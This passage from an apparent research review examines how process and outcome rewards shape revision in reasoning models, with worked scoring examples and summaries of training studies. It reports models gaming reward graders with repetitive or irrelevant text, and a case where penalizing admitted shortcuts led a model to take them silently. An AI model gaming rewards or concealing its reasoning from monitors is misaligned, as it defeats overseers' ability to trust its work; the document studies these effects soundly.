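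The labels after the first mistake seem to have helped mainly by adding data. Yang and colleagues trained a second PRM on the same solutions, each cut off at its first mistake, and had both PRMs pick the best of 64 solutions to each problem. The PRM trained on the full solutions picked a correct one for 79.2% of MATH problems, compared with 78.0% for the PRM trained on the shortened solutions. The gap vanished when the researchers added more shortened solutions until the number of labels matched. On the 2024 AIME, the first PRM still led by 23.3% to 16.7%, but that is a difference of two problems out of 30. The test used only the PRM's score for the last step of each solution, so it shows little about the total reward that a trace with a repair would collect.

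Lee and colleagues found a similar weakness in ProcessBench, a set of solutions in which people have marked the first mistake. Of these solutions, 15.3% contained a wrong step but reached the right answer. PRMs did particularly badly on them compared with graders trained only on final answers. Increasing model size from 1.5 to 7 billion parameters improved the outcome-trained graders but made the PRMs worse. Lee and colleagues suggest that larger PRMs may follow the first-error assumption in their training data more closely.

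They also tested whether the outcome-trained graders had memorized the answers. When they replaced the working in each solution with steps from other solutions, the graders did much worse, so the graders had been relying on the working. But this way of scoring counts any wrong step followed by a right answer as a recovery. It would include the "2 days in a day" solution from the study by Uesato and colleagues, even though the mistake in that solution was never corrected. A PRM should reject such a solution, so these results overstate how often PRMs miss real repairs.

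A PRM can also penalize reflection because it makes traces longer, even when every reflective step is sound. Suppose a PRM wrongly rejects 2% of sound steps, independently of one another, and a solution passes only if every step does. A flawless solution of ten steps then passes 82% of the time, and one of 100 steps only 13%. Lee and colleagues prove more generally that if the errors at different steps aren't too closely correlated, a PRM's expected squared error, measured on a logarithmic scale, grows at least in proportion to the number of steps. For an outcome-trained grader, they derive a limit that doesn't depend on length.

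### Monte Carlo labels that excuse mistakes

Monte Carlo labels have the opposite fault, since a wrong step can get a good label because the model later repaired it. Xie, Xu and colleagues (2026) call these cases false positives in *Towards Robust Process Reward Modeling via Noise-aware Learning*. Monte Carlo labels also produce false negatives, where a correct step gets a poor label because the model failed later.

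False positives are especially common under a widely used rule that counts a step as correct if at least one continuation succeeds. If a model recovers from a certain mistake 30% of the time, the chance that at least one of eight continuations succeeds is 1 − 0.7⁸, or about 94%, so the rule will nearly always mark the mistake as correct. A better solver recovers more often, which makes a false positive even more likely.

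In an example from Xie and colleagues, the problem is to add the smallest and largest prime factors of 10101. The solution correctly factors 10101 as 3 × 7 × 481, but then treats 481 as prime and gives the answer 484. Since 481 = 13 × 37, the correct answer is 3 + 37 = 40. A PRM trained on ordinary Monte Carlo labels scored the false step 88.9 out of 100.

Their remedy is to have a language model read every successful continuation and decide whether it explicitly corrected the step in question. If it did, the continuation counts as a failure for that step. A PRM trained on the revised labels gave the false claim about 481 a score of 42.6. Across ProcessBench, its average score for finding mistakes rose from 30.4 to 44.3. Replacing the labels that differed sharply from the PRM's predictions and then retraining it raised the score further, to 57.4.

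This improves correctness scores, but ProcessBench tests only whether a grader can find the first mistake, so a high score there doesn't show that the grader will treat the steps after a repair fairly. Xie and colleagues also didn't train a solver on their PRM.

The original labels were poor measures of whether a step was correct, but counting recoveries was appropriate for estimating the chance of success. Removing the recoveries would make every repairable mistake look impossible to repair, and a progress score built on the revised labels would discourage mistakes more than their consequences justify.

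The estimates also depend on which model writes the continuations. Yang and colleagues labeled 1,000 solutions twice, using a different model each time, and the labels agreed on only 79% of steps. Agreement fell as solutions got longer, so the estimates are least reliable on the long traces where most backtracking happens.

### Three traces under different rules

An invented example shows how much the choice of scoring rule matters. A solver starts a problem with a 40% chance of success and might write any of three traces. The direct trace goes straight to the answer. The detour makes a mistake, abandons it and reaches the answer. The timid trace makes three true statements that don't help, such as restating the question, and stops without answering. The table shows each step and the estimated chance of success after it.

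| Step | Direct | Detour | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Correct, 0.45 | Correct, 0.45 | True but idle, 0.42 |
| 2 | Correct, 0.60 | Wrong, 0.25 | True but idle, 0.41 |
| 3 | Correct, 0.80 | Abandons the error, 0.50 | True but idle, then stops, 0 |
| 4 | Correct, 1.00 | Correct, 0.80 | |
| 5 | | Correct, 1.00 | |

The next table gives the total reward for each trace. Correctness scores are +1 for a correct step and −1 for a wrong one. A step that abandons the error counts as correct when each step is judged alone.

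| Reward | Direct | Detour | Timid |
|---|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Correctness, each step judged alone | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Correctness under the first-error rule | 4 | −3 | 3 |
| Summed progress | 0.60 | 0.60 | −0.40 |

When each step is judged alone, the detour earns no more than the timid trace, even though the detour solves the problem and the timid trace gives no answer. The first-error rule counts the detour's last four steps as wrong, which puts it six points behind the timid trace. An outcome reward would have to add more than six points to put the detour ahead. The rules proposed by Yang and colleagues would restore the detour's total to 3, because they count both abandoning the error and the steps that follow as correct.

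True but useless statements also inflate the sums. Ten more of them would raise the timid trace's total from 3 to 13, more than three times that of the direct solution. Averaging the scores instead of adding them removes the gain from padding, but both traces then average 1, because a correctness score doesn't distinguish a true step that solves the problem from one that merely avoids mistakes.

*Stop Summation* (Cheng, Qiao and colleagues, 2025) describes this effect in a real training example. The model wrote three preliminary thinking steps and then six solution steps, some of them wrong. Summing the scores made the thinking steps more likely and the faulty solution steps less likely, which pushes a model towards thinking about problems without solving them.

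### Crediting a step with the lowest later score

Cheng and colleagues blame the summing and propose a min-form rule. When researchers use a PRM to choose among finished solutions, they often rank each solution by its worst step, and the min-form rule applies the same standard to training. Let r(t) be the score of step t, n the number of steps, and w the step with the lowest score. The credit for a step is then

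credit(t) = min(r(t), …, r(n)) if t ≤ w

credit(t) = 0 if t > w

Every step up to and including the worst one gets the worst step's score, because the earlier steps led to it. Later steps get no credit. In practice, Cheng and colleagues multiply each score by a weight that grows steeply as the score falls, which gives nearly the same result without changing the rest of the training program. The credit for a step stays within the range of a single score however long the trace is, which made their training runs more stable than summing the scores did.

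However, the rule scores a repaired mistake harshly. Judged individually, the five steps of the detour score +1, −1, +1, +1 and +1. The min-form rule changes these scores to −1, −1, 0, 0 and 0. The sound first step gets the same penalty as the mistake, and the step that abandons the mistake gets no credit. Even after training subtracts an average, the repair gets the same score as any other step after the mistake, including one that builds on the error.

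The min-form rule values a whole trace at its lowest step score. With correctness scores, the direct and timid traces are both worth 1 and the detour is worth −1. The rule removes the reward for padding, but because the steps are scored for correctness, it still ranks the timid trace, which gives no answer, above the detour, which makes a mistake and recovers. If steps were scored for progress, meaning the change in the chance of success, the lowest score would be +0.05 for the direct trace, −0.20 for the detour and −0.41 for the timid trace. The rule would then rank the detour second and the timid trace last.

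### Why progress scores cancel

Summed progress gives the direct trace and the detour the same total because the intermediate values drop out. For the detour, the sum is

(0.45 − 0.40) + (0.25 − 0.45) + (0.50 − 0.25) + (0.80 − 0.50) + (1.00 − 0.80) = 0.60

Every value except the first and last is added once and subtracted once, so these values cancel. Any trace that starts at 0.40 therefore gets a total of 0.60 if it reaches the right answer and −0.40 if it doesn't, whatever happens in between. The detour loses 0.20 for its mistake and regains it by recovering.

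This is a case of a general result in reinforcement learning, which Ng, Harada and Russell proved in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations* (1999). They asked what extra rewards a designer can add to a task to speed up learning without changing which behavior is best. Klassen's slides on the paper, *Policy invariance under reward transformations* (2016), give an example of badly chosen extra rewards. A simulated bicycle rider rewarded for progress towards a goal learned to ride in circles, because it gained reward each time it approached the goal and lost none when it rode away.

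To rule this out, the extra rewards around any closed loop should add up to zero, as lecture slides from Brown University (2024) explain. Ng and colleagues achieve this by giving every state s of the task a number Φ(s), its potential. The extra reward for moving from state s to state s′ is

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

where γ is the discount factor, which makes later rewards count for less if it is below 1. The theorem states that if the extra reward has this form, the same policies are optimal with it as without it. A policy is a rule for choosing what to do in each state.

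The theorem requires the potential to depend only on the state and, in its original version, not to change over time. According to the course notes *Reward Shaping*, Devlin and Kudenko extended the result in 2012 to potentials that do change, which matters when developers update a PRM during training. If γ is 1, attempts must end, and the definition in the notes *Inverse RL* treats the end state separately. Setting the end state's potential to zero satisfies the condition.

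Ng and colleagues also prove a converse, that only extra rewards of this form are guaranteed to preserve the best policies if the designer knows nothing more about the task. *Reward Shaping* adds that the proof makes a strong assumption about the possible moves between states. Written reasoning doesn't fit that assumption, because each step adds to the text and the model can never return to an earlier state, so other step rewards might be harmless on a particular problem. The padded timid trace shows that correctness scores aren't harmless in general, since nothing later subtracts the point earned for an idle statement.

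In the example, the potential is the chance of success, γ is 1, and the outcome reward is given at the last step. The last step of the direct trace then earns 1 for the right answer, plus 0 for the potential of the end state, minus 0.80 for the potential before it. The total of 0.20 equals the step's progress score. A trace's progress scores add up to its outcome reward minus the starting chance of 0.40. Every trace starts from the same chance, so subtracting it doesn't change how the traces rank.

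The cancellation fails if a designer raises all negative progress scores to zero, perhaps to avoid discouraging exploration. The detour would then earn 0.05 + 0 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.80, compared with 0.60 for the direct solution. A model could earn more reward by making mistakes on purpose and repairing them, much as the bicycle did by riding in circles.

A reward can also have the right form but use a potential that can't increase when the solver recovers from a mistake. In *Linking Process to Outcome*, Zhang, Shan and colleagues (2025) estimate h(t), the chance that step t makes a correct answer unreachable, given that the earlier steps did not. Their potential is the logarithm of the chance that a correct answer is still reachable, so each step earns log(1 − h(t)). Idle steps earn about zero, which removes the gain from padding. A repairable mistake should also earn zero, because a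 correct answer is still reachable. But the grader can't always tell which mistakes are repairable. If it estimates h(t) at 0.4 for one that is, the step earns −0.51, and a later repair can't make up the loss because no step can earn more than zero. In the detour, the chance of success rises from 0.25 to 0.50 when the solver abandons its mistake, but their potential can't reflect that increase.

### How far credit reaches back

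The totals don't settle what a model learns, because training adjusts the probability of individual steps. The wrong step in the detour has a progress score of −0.20. If a training method gives each step only its own score, the wrong step becomes less likely even though the trace succeeded. If the method adds up the scores from that step onward, the credit is

−0.20 + 0.25 + 0.30 + 0.20 = 0.55

and the same step becomes more likely. Discounting gives values in between. With γ at 0.5, the later scores count for a half, a quarter and an eighth, and the wrong step earns only about 0.03. The scores are then also no longer of the form the theorem requires, since they leave out γ.

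The 0.55 exaggerates the difference, because it comes from a trace in which the recovery worked. The solver's chance of success after the mistake is only 25%. In the other 75% of cases, the chance falls from 0.45 to zero and the credit is −0.45. On average the wrong step earns

0.25 × 0.55 + 0.75 × (−0.45) = −0.20

which is exactly its own progress score. Over many samples, both methods discourage the mistake equally, and so does an outcome reward. Crediting later scores doesn't protect mistakes in general. It lets a single recovery count in favor of the steps that led to it, at the price of much noisier updates.

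The two methods give different results when the scores are out of date. Suppose the solver gets better at recovering, and its true chance of success after the mistake rises from 25% to 60%, while the grader still scores the mistake at −0.20. A method that uses only the step's own score still discourages the mistake. A method that adds up later scores still gives 0.55 after a success and −0.45 after a failure, but successes are now more common, so the average credit becomes 0.60 × 0.55 − 0.40 × 0.45 = 0.15, and training favors the mistake. The theorem of Ng and colleagues applies to this second method, which pursues the total reward, but not to the first. It also doesn't cover provers in the formula used by Setlur and colleagues, which adds the prover's score for the current step alone.

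The detour also left the solver better placed than before its mistake. The solver's chance of success was 0.45 before the wrong step and 0.50 after abandoning it, perhaps because it had learned that a certain case is impossible. The scoring rules value this productive dead end differently. Together, the wrong step and its abandonment score 0 when each is judged alone, −2 under the first-error rule and +0.05 for progress. If the solver had learned nothing from the failed attempt and used up some of its remaining length, its chance might have returned only to 0.40. The two steps would then have scored −0.05 for progress, with the same correctness scores as before.

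A gain this small is hard to detect. A grader would need about 800 continuations from each point, instead of the usual eight, for a difference of 0.05 to be twice its standard error.

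## Whether models trained on step rewards revise less

Scoring rules show which traces a step reward should favor, but researchers have to train models on step rewards to find out whether the models then revise less. In the most direct comparison, Zhang and colleagues trained a model on three step rewards and counted reflective phrases as training went on.

All three runs started from Qwen2.5-Math-7B, and none of them checked the final answer. In the first run, an ordinary PRM judged each step separately. In the second, the scorer was trained to rank the steps of a trace against one another. The third used the researchers' method, Conditional Reward Modeling, which scores a step by the estimated chance that it makes a correct answer unreachable.

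The researchers measured how many times nine expressions, including "wait", "alternatively" and "let's check", appeared per 1,000 tokens. Under the conditional reward, the count rose steadily, and so did accuracy on MATH problems. Under the other two rewards, the count barely grew, and accuracy collapsed early in training.

### How the conditional reward treats a repaired mistake

The method depends on the idea of a wrong state, which Zhang and colleagues define as a point from which the trace can no longer reach the correct answer. A mistake that the solver recovered from therefore doesn't count, and a trace with the right final answer never entered a wrong state.

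Under this definition, training pushes the scorer's estimated chance of a wrong state towards zero at every step of a trace that ends correctly, including any false step that the solver later repaired. Suppose solvers recover from a certain mistake in nine traces out of ten. A scorer that had learned this would put the chance of a wrong state at about 0.1, and the mistake would score log(0.9), or −0.11. If solvers recovered in only one trace out of ten, it would score log(0.1), or −2.30. The first-error rule would label both mistakes wrong, regardless of how often solvers recover.

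The next table gives accuracy after training, in percent. The first row comes from Cheng and colleagues, who tested the same starting model in their own experiments.

| Reward | MATH | Minerva | OlympiadBench | 2024 AIME | 2023 AMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 71.8 | 29.8 | 35.1 | 13.3 | 47.5 |
| Ordinary PRM | 71.6 | 36.3 | 32.5 | 10.0 | 57.5 |
| Ranking of steps | 72.0 | 34.1 | 34.3 | 13.3 | 52.5 |
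| Conditional reward | 77.8 | 40.0 | 39.3 | 43.3 | 67.5 |
| Outcome reward | 76.2 | 38.6 | 38.0 | 30.0 | 62.5 |
| Conditional and outcome rewards | 80.4 | 43.0 | 42.1 | 33.3 | 72.5 |

The conditional reward did slightly better than the outcome reward on most of these tests, without using any answer key during this training. Its large lead on the AIME is four problems out of 30, and adding the outcome reward reduced that lead by three problems, so the AIME differences are mostly noise. The two ordinary step rewards barely changed the model's scores on MATH and the AIME.

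### Why the comparison doesn't settle the question

The phrase counts from the two ordinary runs are hard to interpret because the models learned to write long, repetitive text, which raised their rewards while their accuracy fell. In one example, a model was asked how many residents of a town owned all four of the items named in the question. It listed the given numbers and then wrote line after line about finding the values of an unrelated function.

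Repetition lowers the number of reflective phrases per 1,000 tokens even if the model reflects as much as before. A trace with four such phrases in 1,000 tokens scores 4. If the model then adds 7,000 tokens of repeated text, the same four phrases score only 0.5. The low counts may therefore be due more to broken training runs than to models learning to revise less.

It is also unclear whether the treatment of repaired mistakes made the difference. All three scorers learned from Math-Shepherd, a set of solutions with Monte Carlo labels, which already tend not to penalize mistakes that a solver can recover from. Zhang and colleagues also tried keeping h(t), their estimate of the chance that step t enters a wrong state, but rewarding 1 − h(t) instead of log(1 − h(t)). Traces became very short, reflective phrases vanished, and accuracy on MATH was 71.4%, again close to the starting model's. Both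 versions defined a wrong state the same way, so the definition can't by itself explain why reflection grew.

The logarithm removes the gain from padding, which probably helps. But if padding were the problem, the version without the logarithm should have produced longer traces, and its traces became shorter. The researchers attribute the difference to their formula's theoretical basis, which doesn't explain why this failure occurred.

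The comparison also has no phrase count for a model trained on outcomes alone, so it doesn't show whether reflection would have grown more without a step reward. It does show that reflection can grow under one, which rules out the strongest form of the critics' claim.

### Thinking without solving

Cheng and colleagues found that training on a PRM can go wrong in ways other than repetition. They trained three Qwen2.5 models on about 8,000 MATH problems, using a PRM trained on the human labels in PRM800K. They compared the usual practice of adding up step scores with their min-form rule, which credits a step with the lowest later score.

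With summed scores, training collapsed at step 25. The model's average over five sets of problems fell from 39.5% at the start to around 30% by step 80. The model had learned to discuss how to approach a problem without solving it. This is close to what the critics predict, since the model had stopped doing the part of the work where it could make mistakes. Adding outcome rewards for a tenth of the problems did not prevent the collapse.

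Another failure pushed models towards fewer steps. Training compares each trace with a baseline taken from the other traces in its group, and in one design Cheng and colleagues subtracted the average step reward once for every step. If that average is 0.1 and each trace receives 0.8 in total, a trace with one step scores 0.7 after the subtraction, one with four steps scores 0.4, and one with twelve steps scores −0.4. The model ended up putting its whole answer into one very long step. Such a baseline discourages revision because trying again adds steps, although a model could still revise its answer within the one long step. The researchers avoided the problem by calculating the baseline per token.

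The min-form rule kept training stable for more than 200 steps, but Cheng and colleagues still eventually saw reward hacking in every run that used the PRM alone. At about training step 270, one model began to output irrelevant phrases such as "Thank you" and "Happy Birthday", or nothing. The PRM scores each reasoning step using only the text up to that point, so it can give a harmless opening a high score even if no solution follows.

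With the min-form rule in place, the researchers used step scores throughout and added outcome rewards by supplying answers for only 800 of the problems. This combination avoided the late collapse and gave the best average accuracy for all three models.

| Starting model | Before training | Step rewards | Outcome rewards | Both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 38.6% | 45.6% | 43.8% | 47.6% |
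| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 39.5% | 49.3% | 48.3% | 53.3% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 33.5% | 40.3% | 40.6% | 43.3% |

For Qwen2.5-Math-7B, nine-tenths of the combined reward's lead over outcome rewards comes from one test, the 2023 AMC, where the model solved 82.5% of problems with the combined reward and 60.0% with outcome rewards. The leads for the other two models are smaller but don't depend on one test. The figures come from the best saved version of each model, so they would not show any later collapse.

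These results partly count against the critics. The min-form rule gives a repaired mistake very little credit, yet models trained on it were about as accurate as models trained on outcomes, and reached the same accuracy in roughly 30% of the training steps. But the results cover only accuracy, length and repetition, and a model can be accurate even if it has become worse at recovering from mistakes. Nobody tested recovery by planting mistakes in these models' traces.

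Outcome rewards can also reinforce repetition. When Cheng and colleagues doubled the weight of the step scores in a run that combined them with outcome rewards, the model began to write long, repetitive responses that happened to end with the right answer. The answer checker marked them correct, and training collapsed within five updates. Marking such responses as wrong helped little, because the model shifted to forms of repetition that the detector missed.

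### Whether collapse is inevitable

Cheng and colleagues conclude that a model will always eventually exploit a PRM if it trains on nothing else. Later experiments suggest that this depends partly on the PRM. *Unsupervised Process Reward Models* (Gadetsky, Kodryan and colleagues, 2026) reused the same training program and min-form rule but compared two new PRMs. Both learned from the solutions in PRM800K, one using the human step labels and the other using a language model's estimates of where the first mistake was.

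Training of Qwen2.5-Math-7B collapsed in fewer than 50 steps with the human-labeled scorer, but ran to the end without signs of reward hacking with the unlabeled one. Training of the smaller Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B with the unlabeled scorer also ran to the end without such signs, and the model's average accuracy on three sets of problems was about four points higher than after training on outcomes. But both scorers eventually failed on the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B.

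Both scorers follow the first-error rule, so the rule alone can't explain the early collapse. Gadetsky and colleagues haven't established why their scorer is harder to exploit. Their result makes it risky to treat a collapsed run as evidence about step rewards in general, since a run using a different scorer trained on the same solutions might not have collapsed. The result also doesn't show how often the models that didn't collapse revised their work.

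### Penalties for faulty searches

Recovery from mistakes is easier to observe when an AI agent searches a database, because the software reports errors and empty results. In *KnowCoder-A1*, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer questions by searching a database. The model could look up types of entity, explore the links around an entity, or run a full query. Before reinforcement learning, it imitated successful traces written by stronger models whose instructions included examples of self-correction.

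The main reward was based on the final answers, with 0.1 added for putting them in the right format. Since a question can have several right answers, incomplete lists earned partial credit. In the first phase of training, the formula was lenient towards incomplete lists. In the second, it gave equal weight to avoiding wrong answers and finding all the right ones.

The researchers then tried subtracting 0.2 for each faulty step, up to a total of 0.5. A step was faulty if its search took longer than 300 seconds, or if it used a type or relation the model had not yet seen in the database, which they counted as a hallucination. The table gives the model's F1 score, which combines the share of its answers that are right with the share of all right answers that it finds.

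| Penalty for faulty steps | WebQSP | CWQ | GrailQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 77.2 | 68.3 | 80.5 |
| Second phase only | 73.3 | 68.0 | 78.1 |
| Both phases | 71.5 | 64.9 | 73.0 |

The penalties lowered scores on all three sets of questions, and lowered them more when applied from the start. Chen and colleagues suggest that the penalties "prematurely penalize exploratory trajectories" that could still have reached correct answers. This closely matches the critics' argument, because penalizing these steps did harm even though both kinds look plainly bad.

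A more specific explanation is that the penalty for faulty steps may lead training to favor incomplete answers. Suppose a question has two right answers. In the first phase, a model that finds only one of them, without a faulty step, earns 0.93 (0.83 for the answer and 0.1 for the format). If the penalty is subtracted from a maximum reward of 1, a model that makes one faulty search, recovers and finds both answers earns only 0.80. In the second phase, the incomplete answer earns 0.77, which is less than the reward for finding both answers after one faulty search (0.80) but more than the reward after two (0.60). The penalty would therefore discourage persistence most in the first phase, which fits the larger losses.

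Some of the penalized searches may not have been mistakes, because a model can correctly guess the name of a relation it hasn't seen, and the penalty would treat that guess as a hallucination. The model trained without penalties also made fewer invalid searches as training went on, so the outcome reward was already reducing them.

Chen and colleagues tracked recovery only for the model trained without penalties. They divided its attempts into direct successes, successes after an error or an empty result, and failures. Successes of both kinds combined grew during training. The number of distinct final queries per question rose at first, then fell as the model settled on the ones that worked. There are no such figures for the penalized models, so their lower scores could mean that they explored less, recovered less often or learned to give incomplete answers.

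### A step reward for useful revision

In writing tasks, a step reward has improved revision. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026) observed in *R²-Write* that reasoning models rarely check their work or backtrack when they write, though they do both in mathematics. The researchers built training examples in which one model drafts a text, a second criticizes it, and the first turns the criticism into its own reflections and revises the draft. They kept only revisions that raised the critic's score.

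An 8-billion-parameter model was first trained to imitate these examples, then trained with reinforcement learning, where its reward depended on how its finished texts compared with good reference texts. In one version, a judge also scored the reflections in the trace. A reflection scored +1 if it identified a real problem, proposed a suitable change and led to that change in the final text, and −1 otherwise. The model received this reward only when its text was at least as good as the reference.

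The reward raised the judged quality of revision from 0.660 to 0.805 on WritingBench, a broad set of writing tasks, and from 0.584 to 0.729 on a set of research reports. It also shortened the traces by 20%. The texts themselves improved less, with their WritingBench score rising from 82.2 to 83.8 and scores on a translation test staying about the same.

Most of the gain in revision quality is to be expected, because Liu and colleagues measured revision by the same three criteria they rewarded. The shorter traces are harder to interpret. The reward is an average over all the reflections in a trace, so a model that writes ten and gets eight right receives 0.6, while a model that writes only its four safest and gets them all right receives 1. This discourages empty reflection, but also uncertain checks that would occasionally find a serious problem.

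Each reward depends on a completed revision, which is important for assessing the critics' claim. The judge evaluates the problem, the proposed change and the final text together, whereas a scorer that stopped at the first mistake would never assess the repair. A step reward can therefore encourage revision when it scores revisions. It is uncertain whether it would do the same for errors in mathematics. On the 2025 AIME, the model scored 64.8%, compared with 65.5% for one trained on writing without the revision examples or the revision reward.

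### Accuracy and messy reasoning in a small model

Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) ran a more controlled comparison in *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, but gave less attention to revision. They trained a half-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, changing only the reward. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the reference solution, with a penalty for traces more than 1.5 times as long as the reference. In the next table, accuracy is measured on all 1,319 test questions, but the other columns are based on only 45.

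| Reward | Accuracy | Logically valid traces | Average difference in steps from the reference | Steps matching the reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the starting model | 33.1% | 56% | 3.0 | 79% |
| Outcome only | 53.8% | 40% | 3.6 | 77% |
| Steps only | 63.7% | 22% | 6.5 | 64% |
| 90% steps, 10% outcome | 61.1% | 60% | 3.5 | 84% |

The step reward gave the highest accuracy, ten points above the outcome reward. The paper's abstract says the steps-only model produced more valid reasoning and lengths closer to the reference, but in the measurements its traces were the least often valid and the furthest from the reference length. It also had the lowest share of matching steps, even though it was rewarded for that share. With 45 questions and a single run for each reward, some of these differences may be due to chance.

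Mixing rewards also had uneven effects. Weighting steps and outcomes equally gave 57.4%, but weighting steps at 10% and outcomes at 90% gave 49.3%, lower than rewarding outcomes alone. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two rewards conflicted, though another run might have reversed the order.

Palandye and colleagues observed that the steps-only model sometimes duplicated steps or drifted away from the problem before returning to the right calculation. Step rewards therefore didn't remove every detour in this model, but the researchers didn't measure whether returning from detours became more or less common. GSM8K is also a poor test of exploration, since its problems need few changes of approach. The last calculation in a reference solution usually gives the answer, so the step reward included much of the outcome reward.

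### A combined reward that penalizes sudden drops

*Process Rewards for Outcome-Guided Reasoning Steps in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (Rezaei Ravari, Lehmann and Vahdati, 2026) uses step scores without letting them override the final answer. The model writes several solutions to each problem, and the method subtracts the average step score of the wrong solutions from each wrong solution's score. This raises the reward for wrong solutions with above-average step scores and lowers it for those with below-average scores, without changing the group's total reward.

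In one example, the model has to maximize an expression in four variables. It assumes that all four are equal and gets 3/4, although the correct maximum is about 0.81. The reasoning looks orderly, so the process reward model (PRM) gives it a score of 0.736. Wrong solutions to that problem average 0.643, and the bonus is the difference between the two scores, only 0.093.

With a 1.5-billion-parameter model and eight attempts per problem during training, this method scored 74.9% on MATH, compared with 68.4% for outcome rewards alone. Using the PRM's scores without the subtraction gave 67.8%, slightly worse than not using them at all, and traces grew longer on some of the harder tests.

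The researchers also report two rough measures of exploration. The method beat outcome rewards at one, five and ten attempts, and the gap did not close with more attempts. The model's entropy, a measure of how evenly it spreads probability over possible next words, fell more smoothly during training. Neither result suggests that the step scores narrowed exploration, but ten attempts are too few to rule it out. In experiments by Setlur and colleagues, the disadvantage of outcome rewards appeared only at 64 attempts or more.

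One part of the method should discourage visible corrections. It divides each trace into groups of three steps and lowers a group's score if the scores within it vary a lot. Suppose three steps score 0.9, 0.2 and 0.9 because the model makes a mistake and recovers. Their average is 0.67, but with the published settings the group gets only 0.42. Three mediocre steps that each score 0.67 would still get 0.67. A correct solution that recovers from a mistake therefore gets a smaller bonus than an equally good solution without the drop in score.

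Yet this penalty raised accuracy, from 71.8% to 74.9% on MATH and from 50.5% to 59.0% on the 2023 AMC. Rezaei Ravari and colleagues attribute the gain to removing unreliable PRM scores, since a sudden drop may be the grader's error and not the solver's. The model may also have made fewer mistakes, or it may have become worse at recovering from them even though its accuracy didn't fall. Their measurements can't distinguish these possibilities.

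### What the runs measured

The table compares the runs by what researchers rewarded and what they measured.

| Study | What was rewarded | What was measured | Result | Main confound |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhang and colleagues | Keeping a correct answer within reach, or two ordinary step scores | Reflective phrases per 1,000 tokens | Rose under the first, barely grew under the others | The ordinary runs collapsed into repetition |
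| Cheng and colleagues | Step correctness, with or without outcomes | Accuracy, length and repetition | Summed scores led to thinking without solving; min-form scores with some outcomes did best | No recovery test |
| Gadetsky and colleagues | Step correctness, from two scorers | Accuracy and collapse | One scorer caused rapid collapse and the other often didn't | Cause of the difference unknown |
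| Chen and colleagues | Correct answers, with or without penalties for faulty searches | Answer quality | Penalties lowered scores, more so from the start | Recovery tracked only without penalties |
| Liu and colleagues | Good texts and useful revisions | Judged revision and trace length | Better revision, 20% shorter traces | The measure used the reward's own criteria |
| Palandye and colleagues | Matching reference steps, correct answers or both | Accuracy and trace validity | Steps alone were most accurate but least often valid | One run each, 45 traces |
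| Rezaei Ravari and colleagues | Correct answers and relative step scores | Accuracy over several attempts, entropy | Better than outcomes alone at up to ten attempts | Too few attempts to test diversity well |

Only Zhang and colleagues compared how often models trained with different step rewards use reflective phrases, and counting phrases is a weak substitute for measuring how often a model recovers from its mistakes. Their list of phrases, like DeepSeek's, includes "however", which can appear when a model isn't checking its work. Kang and colleagues also found that even real checks usually leave the answer unchanged.

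Chen and colleagues come closer to measuring recovery, because their categories show whether the agent succeeded after an error. But they report recoveries as a share of all attempts, which falls when errors become rarer. Calculating a recovery rate would require separating failures that followed an error from those that didn't.

Text is also an uncertain guide to behavior because a step reward acts on what the model writes, so it may change the writing more than the reasoning behind it. In *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (October 2026), Google reports that when a training run accidentally penalized shortcuts in a model's written reasoning, openly discussed shortcuts fell by 61%, but the share taken without mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. Step rewards could hide revision in the same way. If admitting a mistake lowers the reward, a model may continue with the corrected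 value and never write that it was wrong, which would look like lost self-correction in a phrase count. If a judge rewards reflection, a model may write more of it for show. Liu and colleagues guard against this by requiring the final text to contain the promised change.

The evidence is also limited because the models trained on these rewards had at most 8 billion parameters, and models of that size tend to recover from mistakes less reliably than larger ones. DeepSeek dropped step rewards in large-scale training but published no figures, so its decision is not evidence about whether they reduce revision.

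## Dead ends and errors in the history of mathematics

The case against step rewards depends partly on the claim that mathematicians solve hard problems through mistakes and abandoned attempts. Training runs can't test that claim, but historians and mathematicians have described several famous errors in enough detail to show how a step-by-step grader would have marked them and whether rejecting them would have lost something useful.

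### Kempe's four-color proof

In 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colors are enough for any map in which neighboring countries must differ in color. He supposed that some maps need five and took one with the fewest countries. Such a map has a country with five or fewer neighbors, because the average number of neighbors in a map of F countries is 6 − 12/F when three countries meet at every corner. Removing that country leaves a smaller map, so four colors are enough for the rest. Kempe then had to show that he could put the country back without needing a fifth color.

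Suppose the missing country has four neighbors, colored red, yellow, green and blue in that order around it. MacTutor's *The four colour theorem* describes how Kempe freed a color for it. He followed the chain of alternating red and green countries that starts at the red neighbor. If the chain doesn't reach the green neighbor, he can swap red and green along it, which leaves red free. If it does, it separates the yellow and blue neighbors, and he can swap yellow and blue on one side of it.

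When a country has five neighbors, one color appears twice among them, and Kempe made two color swaps at once. Each swap is valid alone, but together they can give two adjoining countries the same color. Percy Heawood pointed this out in 1890. According to Sipka's *Alfred Bray Kempe's "Proof" of the Four-Color Theorem*, Heawood drew a map on which the method fails, and other mathematicians had missed the problem. In the 11 years before that, Kempe won great acclaim, and the physicist P. G. Tait published two papers on the theorem. According to MacTutor, Tait's papers contain clever ideas and basic errors.

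Most of Kempe's method survived. With five colors, a single swap is enough to deal with five neighbors, and Heawood used this to prove that no map needs more than five colors. The course notes *The Five-Colour Theorem* still give much the same proof. Kenneth Appel and Wolfgang Haken proved the four-color theorem in 1976 with the help of a computer, and BookOfProofs' *Kempe, Alfred Bray* traces two fundamental ideas in their proof to Kempe's paper.

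Scoring the correctness of each step perfectly would have worked well on Kempe's proof, giving full marks to everything before the case of five neighbors and marking down only that case. The first-error rule would also have given credit for the color chains, because the mistake comes so late. An outcome reward would have done worse. A checker that looked only at the conclusion would have rewarded the false step, since four colors are in fact enough, and one that tested the whole proof would have marked down the chains along with the mistake. But a perfect step grader is hard to find, and one no better than the mathematicians of 1880 would have approved every line.

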